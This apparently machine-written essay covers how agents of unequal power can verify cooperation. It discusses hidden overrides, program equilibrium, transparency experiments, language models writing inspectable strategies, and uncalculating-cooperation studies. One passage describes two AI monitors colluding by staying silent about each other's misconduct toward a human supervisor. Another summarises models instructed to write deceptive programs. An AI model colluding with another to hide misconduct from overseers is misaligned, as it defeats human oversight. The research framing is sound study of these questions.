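Looking helps because the predictor keeps the extra bit's actual value when it works out what the agent would have done. An agent that has seen a fact the predictor leaves unchanged can still choose any rule it could have chosen before, so the information can't lower its expected payoff. If the predictor also changed the extra bit in its imagined case, the agent would do better to choose a rule without looking. The proof uses ordinary probabilities and doesn't strictly apply to logical inductors, though the post says the same lesson should hold for them.

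In "agent simulates predictor", the agent can study the amounts of money and the predictor's method before choosing a rule, because they stay the same whatever rule it adopts. The forecast changes with the rule, so the agent should choose its rule before learning the forecast. But this argument depends on research having no downside, which is false when the predictor is weak. If the agent bases its rule on a billion steps of otherwise harmless research, the predictor may be unable to work out which rule the agent chose, and will then leave the box empty.

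## How the small agent can know that the large one has limited itself

A large agent benefits from choosing a rule simple enough for the small one to work out only if the small one also knows that this rule will decide the large agent's move. Otherwise, the large agent could display a rule such as "copy the other player's move", wait until the small agent relies on it, and then override it and defect.

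Suppose the small agent thinks the displayed rule will decide the large agent's move with probability v, and that otherwise the large agent will defect. If the small agent cooperates, it gets 3 when the rule decides and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 3v. If it defects, it gets 1 either way, so it should cooperate only if v is above 1/3. But if the small agent cooperates, a large agent that can override its rule unseen gets 4 instead of 3 by defecting. The small agent can foresee this, so if it has no way to check, v falls to zero and both defect.

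The online essay *Four levels of understanding decision theory* distinguishes knowing why cooperation works from being able to carry it out. At the highest level, others can verify that an agent's decision depends only on a fairly simple algorithm that it shows them, even though the agent may still be free to rewrite its own code. People probably struggle to reach this level. Two people who cooperate may credit their grasp of decision theory when they are really acting out of friendliness or a sense of honor.

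### Contracts as small shared computations

In an online discussion about trade between parties that can't communicate, Nesov proposed that large agents coordinate through small "contracts". A contract is a computation that both parties give some influence over their behavior before they look at its output. The output specifies what each party should do in each situation. Since both parties follow the same computation, it can take all the situations into account together, much as an updateless agent chooses one policy for everything it might observe.

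Nesov counts laws, social norms and moral principles as contracts. Each governs only a narrow part of a person's behavior, but in the same way for many people. A contract can be far simpler than the agents that use it, so they don't have to simulate each other in detail.

Another participant considered a large, inscrutable agent that makes a small, understandable one and gives it some power. The participant thought the small agent's offers would be as hard to judge as the large agent's own, because they ultimately come from the large agent. Nesov answered that 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum and for whatever reason. The reasons for running a computation determine whether it gets any influence, but not its result.

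The participant then asked how anyone could know that the "giant messy agent" will follow the contract, rather than break it after its partner has spent resources on it. Parties that interact repeatedly can inspect the contract, or the program the other side sends, before they go further, but parties that never interact have no chance to do this.

Nesov replied that each party only has to follow the contract, not find out whether others do. If it matters how many others comply, the contract itself must estimate this, without using facts about any one party's situation. The contract needs information only about the class of possible partners as a whole. For example, an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough parties join, may depend on how many such agents there are but not on who they are.

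The arithmetic argument answers the first objection. A small agent that has the contract's text can work out the result, even if the large agent that wrote it is devious. But the second objection still holds under Nesov's own distinction, because the large agent still determines whether the contract has any influence. The point about classes helps an agent that deals with many partners and can tolerate some cheating. With the payoffs used here, such an agent gains by cooperating if more than a third of its partners obey a contract to copy its move. The reply doesn't explain why that many would obey if nobody could see them cheat, and it gives an agent with a single partner no way to tell whether that partner will obey.

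The participant also suggested reading large agents before they become large. A small agent could openly commit itself, and a somewhat larger partner could read the commitment and do its part. Once the small agent had grown, it could verify what the partner did and then keep its commitment. This works only if the commitment survives the growth, and the participant warned that an agent may make very bad choices while still small.

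### Handing the move to a ten-line program

If the two agents can communicate, the large one can hand over its move in the Prisoner's Dilemma to a program like this:

```
 1  wait for the small agent's move, for up to 60 seconds
 2  if no move has arrived:
 3      play "defect"
 4      stop
 5  if the small agent can still change its move:
 6      play "defect"
 7      stop
 8  if the move is "cooperate":
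 9      play "cooperate"
10  otherwise, play "defect"
```

The small agent can check every path through these lines. The program reaches line 9 if and only if the small agent's final decision is to cooperate. The small agent therefore gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and both agents get 3. The large agent may spend a trillion steps simulating the small one, but no line of the program uses the results.

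By reading the program, the small agent learns only what these ten lines do. It also needs to know that these are the lines that will run, that the large agent has no other way to enter a move, and that the program will receive the small agent's real move. If the large agent controlled the input, it could report "defect" whatever the small agent had chosen, and the program would then defect. No proof about the ten lines can establish these facts, because they concern the program's surroundings. A referee that both agents trust could establish them by running the program itself and accepting the large agent's move only from the program.

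An imperfect inspection by the small agent can be enough. Suppose the large agent decides whether to build in a hidden override, and the inspection then finds any override with probability h. If the small agent finds one, it defects and both get 1. Otherwise, it cooperates. With an override, the large agent gets h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 3h on average. Without one, it gets 3. The large agent does better without an override if h is above 1/3 and it can't add one after the inspection.

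### Seeing only part of the other program

In practice, agents often have only partial knowledge of each other's programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A "transparency map" specifies which belief each submitted program produces in its opponent. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. If the belief always identifies the exact program, the setting is the standard one for program equilibrium.

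One of the paper's theorems applies when each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Program equilibria without randomization can then produce only the outcomes of the original game's equilibria, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Suppose two programs cooperate with each other, and one owner switches to a lookalike that defects. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates. The owner gets 4 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

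A small agent needs a sign of cooperation that a program with an override could not produce. It doesn't have to identify the large agent's program or understand most of it. Tests of behavior often don't provide such a sign. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an observer sees only how a program responds to certain test inputs, the owner can change the program's responses to all other inputs without being noticed. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction.

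The paper also determines the outcome when a FairBot plays a CUPOD with the same proof budget, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof yields another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the two moves alike. The swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD and CUPOD into FairBot, so the two must make opposite moves against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever budget they share.

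A version of PrudentBot with a limited budget may be less cooperative than the original. To cooperate with FairBot, it must prove that one of FairBot's searches fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within a budget as large as the search's own. If it doesn't, PrudentBot and FairBot defect against each other, and so do two PrudentBots. A designer who wants a program to be easy to verify should therefore make its cooperation depend on finding something rather than on failing to find something. The ten-line program meets this standard because it cooperates only when it has received a final move to cooperate.

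Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much the players need to know about their opponent's identity. They used eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Each program has a caution level α, and cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it recognized it. Even a program with sound proofs can then be exploited, because its opponent may be one it would not cooperate with if it recognized it. They defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits.

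In simulated populations where the more successful programs became more common, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α at 0.8 and signals based on the programs' behavior, the share of populations that reached full cooperation went from none at a transparency of 0.47 to all at 0.48. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals were based on similarities in the source code. With α at 1, cooperation required full transparency.

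The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs, so they probably won't carry over to other settings. None of the eight programs is a copy of FairBot with a hidden override. If such copies were common and produced the same signals as FairBot, even a precise description of FairBot would be weak evidence of cooperation.

Transparency can also help agents cooperate against someone else. Suppose two AI systems check each other's work for a human supervisor. Each gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. Staying silent is therefore cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the supervisor wants both systems to defect by reporting. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control how much the systems can learn about each other.

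### How strongly each agent responds to the other

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers, which are closer to what a neural network learns. In the simplest version, player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, each between −5 and 5. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(x + γy) and player 2 with probability σ(y + γx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The "coupling" γ measures how strongly each player's behavior responds to the other's number, with no response when γ = 0.

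Both players start near zero, where each cooperates about half the time, and repeatedly adjust their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Each player's payoff here is 3 times the other's probability of cooperating, plus its own probability of defecting. If a player raises its number so that its probability of cooperating rises by a small amount s, it loses s directly. The other player's probability of cooperating then rises by γs, which adds 3γs to the first player's payoff. The change raises that payoff overall if 3γs is greater than s, that is, if γ is above 1/3. Below that threshold, both players drift toward defection.

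Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold for other payoffs too, and their simulations of four games matched it closely. But a coupling above the threshold only makes cooperation attractive at the start and doesn't guarantee that full cooperation is stable. For example, if the coupling γ is 0.7 and both players have reached 5, both almost always cooperate. If one player then moves down to −4, its probability of cooperating falls to 38%, while the other's falls only to 90%. The first player's payoff rises from 3 to about 3.32, so it has a reason to move. When γ is 1.5, no such move raises the player's payoff.

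The model gives both players the same coupling, but the calculation shows that each player's incentive comes from the other player's coupling. If the small agent can't read the large one's number, its own coupling is zero, and the large agent has no reason to move toward cooperation, however closely it tracks the small one. The large agent has such a reason only if the small agent can read it and respond.

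A further experiment let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. They learned to cooperate when they began with a coupling of 1.5, but did not reliably do so when they began with no response to either number. Access to another agent's inner workings is therefore of little use to a learner that hasn't already begun to use it. These results assume complete access and two players in symmetric positions, so they don't show what happens when one side sees much more than the other.

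### Language models that write visible programs

Language models can now read and write code well enough for researchers to test some of these ideas. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could predict from the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. A small agent benefits from readers that don't depend on names, since misleading names are easy to write. However, the strategies in this test were written to play a game rather than to fool a reader.

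A second experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner allowed deception. The model Kimi K2 played both sides and wrote a new Python program for each side in each of ten stages. The two programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Each program received its opponent's source code when it ran, and the model could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Depending on the run, the researchers told each side to maximize its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to deceive where this would help.

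Only the sides instructed to deceive made much use of feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. These sides did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest cooperators lost only moderate amounts to them. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time, often turning into variants of tit for tat. Repeated play could have produced much of this cooperation even if the programs could not see each other's code, so the experiment is only weak evidence about single encounters.

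Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that agents should express their strategies as code because other agents can't make sense of a neural network's millions of parameters. In their method, a language model reads the opponent's code, writes a best response, and revises it based on the payoffs and whether the code runs. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a similar method and can also prompt the model to explain its strategy in comments. A small agent shouldn't rely on these comments, because they don't affect what the program does.

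A large agent does less damage to cooperation when it picks the best response to the small agent's code than when it picks the best response to the small agent's move. For example, FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so no program scores higher against FairBot than one that FairBot can prove will cooperate. A large agent that looks for the best program can therefore end up cooperating, while one that takes FairBot's move as fixed and looks for the best reply would defect.

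*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) removes the possibility of an override. Glass imagines an advanced civilization that meets a weaker one and can study how it makes decisions. In the game, each player submits a short text describing its strategy. One player, the dictator, can split 60 units equally with the other or keep them all. A language model reads both texts to determine what the dictator's text implies. The dictator can't show one rule and follow another, because the model's reading of the displayed text settles whether the units are split.

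Glass ran every pairing of nine strategies, including each strategy against itself. The winner, Mirror, shares only with players that would share with it, and scored 59.1 points in total. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4. Being easy to read mattered because a player gained about five times as many points from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. A cooperative strategy therefore lost far more when others misread it as selfish than when it shared with the wrong player. Two other models, used as alternative judges, agreed with the original judge on 96% and 98% of the decisions.

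This is good evidence that language models can apply a displayed rule consistently, but weaker evidence that a strong player would submit one. Each strategy in the tournament is dictator and recipient equally often, whereas a player that knew it would always be the dictator would get 4.11 points by taking everything and 3.43 by sharing, whatever text the other player submitted. Some of the cooperation also comes from the judging model, which chose sharing for two Mirrors when both taking would also have been consistent.

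Other experiments rely on outside enforcement. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models in a bargaining task negotiate contracts that range from formal to everyday language. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four kinds of mechanism for sustaining cooperation, including contracts and third-party mediators, across four games and six models. With a binding contract, the small agent doesn't need to verify how the large one makes its decisions, as long as an enforcer can interpret the contract correctly and is strong enough to hold the large agent to it.

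## Evidence from people and language models on cooperating without calculating

People can't prove to each other which rule will decide their next move, but they notice how others reach decisions. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper seems more dependable than one who first asks how many pages it has. If this impression benefits the quick helper, real agents can sometimes do better by visibly thinking less.

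"Thinking less" can mean several things, and the available studies test different ones:

- **Not checking one's own costs.** The agent decides whether to cooperate without finding out what cooperation will cost it this time.
- **Not simulating the other player.** The agent doesn't work out what the other player will do.
- **Not reasoning at length.** The agent decides after little thought, whatever the thought is about.

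The colleague who doesn't ask about the page count isn't checking how much work is involved. They may still know the author very well, and may have thought for years about what they owe their colleagues.

### The envelope game

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, turned this intuition into a repeated game between two players, here called the helper and the partner. Each round has four steps:

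1. The helper receives an envelope that contains the size of the temptation to defect in this round. The temptation is low with probability p, which is more than 1/2, and otherwise high.
2. The helper opens the envelope or leaves it closed.
3. The helper cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen both choices, continues or ends the relationship. If the partner continues, there is another round with probability w.

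If the helper cooperates, the helper gets a and the partner gets b. If the helper defects, the helper gets c_L when the temptation is low and c_H when it is high, and the partner gets d, which is negative. Both c_L and c_H are larger than a, so the helper always gets more within the round by defecting, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By assumption, pb + (1 − p)d is also negative, so the partner loses on average by dealing with a helper who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

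Suppose the partner leaves as soon as the helper either looks or defects. A helper who always cooperates without looking gets a per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A helper who looks will lose the relationship anyway, and so might as well defect whatever the envelope contains. That brings the average temptation, once. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c_L + (1 − p) × c_H.

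Now suppose the partner doesn't mind looking and leaves only after a defection. The helper can then open every envelope and wait for a high temptation. To keep cooperating even then, the helper must value the relationship more than the high temptation itself:

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_H.

This condition is harder to meet, because the largest temptation exceeds the average one. When the value of the relationship lies between the two, cooperation can last only if the helper doesn't look at the size of the temptation.

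For example, let a = b = 1, p = w = 0.9, c_L = 2 and d = −20. The relationship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to the helper. The table shows what happens for three sizes of the high temptation.

| High temptation | Average temptation | Can cooperation last if the helper looks? | Can it last if the helper doesn't look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 4.8 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 11.8 | No | No |

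When the high temptation is 30, a helper who looks will take the 30 when it comes up. The partner would then average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round, so the partner leaves after the first look. If the helper never looks, each player gets 10 in total.

If the partner ignored whether the helper looked, the helper could collect about 20.5 in total and the partner would lose about 5.8. The partner therefore has to react when the helper looks, even though looking itself does no harm. Hoffman and colleagues show that reacting is worthwhile if there is even a small chance that the helper looks. A second, worse equilibrium always exists, in which the helper always defects and the partner always leaves.

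### When not looking works

Players don't have to understand any of this to cooperate without looking. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread, as they might through learning or evolution. Some populations that started with random mixtures of strategies settled on cooperating without looking. This outcome was stable only if enough partners left when the helper looked. In the example with a temptation of 30, the payoffs imply that about 63% of partners must leave. If fewer do, helpers gain by opening the envelope and taking the occasional 30.

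The partner must also be able to tell whether the helper has looked. Suppose the partner notices a look with probability h. A helper who looks in one round, and defects only if the temptation is high, gets an average of 3.9 in that round. With probability 0.81(1 − h), the temptation is low, the partner notices nothing and the game continues, which is worth another 10. The total is 3.9 + 8.1(1 − h), which is less than the 10 the helper gets by not looking if h is above about 0.25. So the helper does better not to look even if the partner misses almost three-quarters of all looks.

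Hoffman and colleagues argue that people often can't hide that they are calculating, because they ask questions, hesitate or blush. Careful thought also increases pupil size and heart rate. A computer program shows no such signs unless its partner can inspect it, so a large agent that privately checks how much it would lose by cooperating raises the same problem as one with a hidden override.

The economist Robert Frank had earlier argued that people in love visibly commit themselves to staying with their partners. Critics objected that someone could be in love today and leave tomorrow. The envelope game avoids this objection because the helper can defect in every round but doesn't know when defecting would benefit them most.

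The same idea can apply to a single encounter. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) proposes a model in which people who don't look at the payoffs show that a large temptation won't sway them, which makes them more attractive partners. Suppose cooperating always brings the helper 3, while defecting brings 2 nine times out of ten and 8 otherwise. Defecting is worth 2.6 on average, so a helper who can't look prefers to cooperate, but one who has looked will defect one time in ten. If the partner gains 1 from cooperation and loses 20 from defection, the partner will deal only with the helper who hasn't looked.

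In all these games, the helper ignores a fact about its own payoffs, whereas a large agent that runs a full simulation learns the small agent's move. If the envelope contained that move, leaving it closed wouldn't be enough to produce cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting would still be the best response. The helper in the envelope game cooperates because of the rounds still to come, and the helper in the single encounter cooperates because defecting usually gives it a lower payoff. A large agent needs a reason like these to cooperate before it can gain by not looking.

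### Experiments on helping without checking the cost

If cooperation is usually worthwhile, people may make it a habit to save the effort of working out each case. If saving effort is their only reason, they should cooperate without calculating equally often whether or not anyone is watching, whereas people who avoid calculation to seem trustworthy should do so more when others can see how they decide.

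*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, participants could check the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators proved more trustworthy.

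The first experiment closely matches the envelope game because it tests whether people check their own costs. The second combines this with how long they reason. Neither tests whether people avoid predicting another player's actions.

Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one central result from each of 26 papers. They chose most of the papers because traders in a forecasting market thought them especially likely or unlikely to replicate, but they picked the paper by Jordan and colleagues and one other at random. The retest of the Jordan paper used a sample of 1,826, compared with 735 in the original, and didn't find a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

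The larger sample makes this failure hard to dismiss. Holzmeister and colleagues designed each retest to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. Of the 26 results they retested, 14 replicated, and in the other 12 the new effects averaged about 3% of the original size. But the retest of Jordan and colleagues' paper covered only one of its several results, so the others may still hold.

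FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this failed attempt. In a second attempt, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) replicated the finding that people who helped without checking the cost were more trustworthy than those who checked. They found mixed evidence that observers placed more trust in the people who hadn't checked.

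*Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought* reports that the researchers committed in advance to a plan for five experiments with 13,060 participants and 41 hypotheses. The first experiment repeated the cost-checking design and added a condition in which people could pay to punish someone who had cheated a third person. Punishing without checking the cost didn't signal trustworthiness. But among people who decided *not* to punish, those who hadn't checked the cost were more trustworthy than those who had.

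The second experiment examined whether people considered how their action would affect its target. Engeler and Raihani expected observers to trust punishers more if the punishers first considered the harm they would do, but found no evidence of this. Whether people considered how much good their help would do affected observers' views of them more if they then refused to help than if they helped.

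Helping without calculating benefits the helper only if others notice and respond, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The evidence is better that people who help this way deserve trust. A person choosing a partner may therefore be right to prefer someone who helps without calculating, but the helper can't count on being rewarded for it.

The experiments also do not establish why uncalculating helpers are more trustworthy. In the envelope game, a helper who would cooperate with the envelope closed might defect after opening it, but generous people in the experiments may just be less interested in the cost. If so, not looking would reveal people's character without changing their behavior, and a selfish agent would not become more reliable if it stopped checking its costs.

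### Deciding quickly

Other studies directly test how the length of reasoning affects cooperation by making people decide quickly or slowly. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more in an economic game when they had to decide quickly. This suggested that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that further thought makes them selfish.

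*Registered Replication Report*, which later repeated the experiment, casts doubt on this conclusion. When the researchers counted only participants who had kept to the time limits, as the original article did, the fast group contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the slow group, compared with 15.31 points in the original. But this comparison can be misleading, because people who keep to a short deadline may differ from those who miss it.

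Suppose half the participants are generous and decide quickly, while the other half are selfish and need more time. If the researchers exclude everyone who misses the deadline, the fast group will be mostly generous people, while the slow group will still contain both kinds. The fast group will then contribute more on average even if the deadline changed nobody's decision.

The report therefore also compared everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they obeyed the time limit. In the original data, the difference was 8.6 points. Together, the replication's two analyses were consistent with this kind of selection and with time pressure having no effect on cooperation.

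Hoffman and colleagues note that people who cooperate tend to decide faster than people who defect. An observer can therefore learn something from a quick decision, even if hurrying selfish people wouldn't make them cooperate. In an experiment Hoffman and colleagues cite, participants read about people who had returned a lost wallet. The participants judged those who returned it without hesitation more favorably than those who hesitated.

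### Language models with and without long reasoning

Language models allow a similar comparison because some reason at length before they answer and others answer almost at once. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares the two kinds in games of cooperation and punishment, using models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families. The paper draws a parallel between these models and the people in Rand's study, since in both groups more reasoning went with less generosity.

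This comparison tests only the effect of reasoning at length. It doesn't test whether a model gains by not checking what it stands to lose, since a model that answers at once has normally still read the payoffs in its instructions. Nor does it test the effect of a full simulation, because a model can reason at length about another player without being able to run that player's decision process.

The cause of any difference is also hard to identify, because two models from the same family may differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. A model trained to solve mathematics and programming problems might treat a game as another problem with a correct answer, and look for the most profitable move even if it had to answer briefly. To separate the two causes, one would have to vary how long a single model reasons. Results for models available in 2025 may not hold for later models.

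Even a clear drop in cooperation would not show that models do better by reasoning less. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that cooperates by reflex gets 0 against a defector, while one that reasons and then defects gets 1. The reflex helps the model only if the other player can see it and responds by cooperating. In a fair test, each player would therefore learn whether its opponent had reasoned at length before choosing its own move. This would repeat with models what Jordan and colleagues did with people.

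Longer reasoning may also favor cooperation when the game is repeated. A model that thinks longer should get better at finding its best response, which is to defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma but to cooperate in most rounds against tit for tat.

### Agents that model each other's motives

Other simulations show that agents can cooperate more by reasoning more about each other. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers other players' motives from their actions. It values its own payoff fully and another player's payoff in proportion to the probability it currently assigns to that player being a Bayesian Reciprocator too.

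In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore cooperates when 3B > 1, or B > 1/3. It starts with B at 0.5, so it cooperates at first and then continues or stops depending on what it learns.

In one of the paper's examples, which has the same costs and benefits, Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. Bob initially believes there is a 50% chance that Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator, a 25% chance that she is selfish and a 25% chance that she is an unconditional altruist. Players act by mistake with a probability of 2.5%.

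If Alice moves first and keeps her money, Bob becomes more than 90% sure that she is selfish, because either of the other types would have given unless it made a mistake. If Bob kept his own money first and Alice then keeps hers, he thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator, because a Bayesian Reciprocator would have concluded that Bob was probably selfish and refused to give. Bob therefore gives on his next turn.

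To tell justified refusals from selfish ones, Bob must consider what Alice believes about him. This could lead to a regress, in which Bob models Alice's beliefs about his beliefs about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by assuming that both players know they have seen the same events. Bob can then treat Alice's beliefs as those of an outside observer who saw those events, so he needs only one such model instead of one for each level of the regress. The method would suit a small agent because it doesn't require running the other player's reasoning step by step.

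In the simulated populations of 10, more successful players gradually replaced less successful ones. The payoffs and the number of options changed from one interaction to the next. Selfish players dominated when each pair interacted fewer than three times, but the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type in longer games. With nine interactions per pair, it outcompeted selfish players if fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes.

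It could also cooperate with players it would meet only once, if it had seen how they treated others. This worked even when more than 20% of actions were mistakes. Observation errors did more damage, and selfish players took over when the error rate reached 7.5%. The players still assumed that everyone had seen the same events, so each could misjudge what the others believed.

The Bayesian Reciprocator also did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit for tat and several other simple rules. Unconditional defection often won against the simple rules alone when mistakes were common, games were short, or cooperation brought only small benefits. Adding the Bayesian Reciprocator made cooperation possible in many of these cases.

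These results are consistent with the argument that a full simulation can destroy cooperation. The Bayesian Reciprocator learns about the other player's motives and values that player's payoff if the motives match its own. Even if it knew the other player's next move, cooperating would still lower its own payoff by 1 and raise the other player's by 3, so it would have the same reason to cooperate. The large agent in the earlier examples values only its own payoff. Selfish players in the study's simulations never cooperate, and the study doesn't test whether better models of others would change that.

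The Bayesian Reciprocator checks how much it would give up by cooperating, which would make it a poor helper in the envelope game. In the example with a high temptation of 30, cooperating gives the two players 1 + 1 = 2 in total, and defecting gives them 30 − 20 = 10. A Reciprocator certain that its partner is of its own type would therefore defect whenever the temptation was high. The partner would lose 1.1 per round on average, so it would do better to leave.

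If the two players took turns as the helper, both would do better if each looked when helping. Each would average 3.9 as the helper and −1.1 as the partner, a total of 2.8 over two rounds, compared with 2 if neither looked. In the simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, any player may be the one who decides, so a sacrifice in one interaction can be repaid in another. A small agent that is always the partner never has a chance to receive the 30, so it has good reason to prefer a large agent that leaves the envelope closed.
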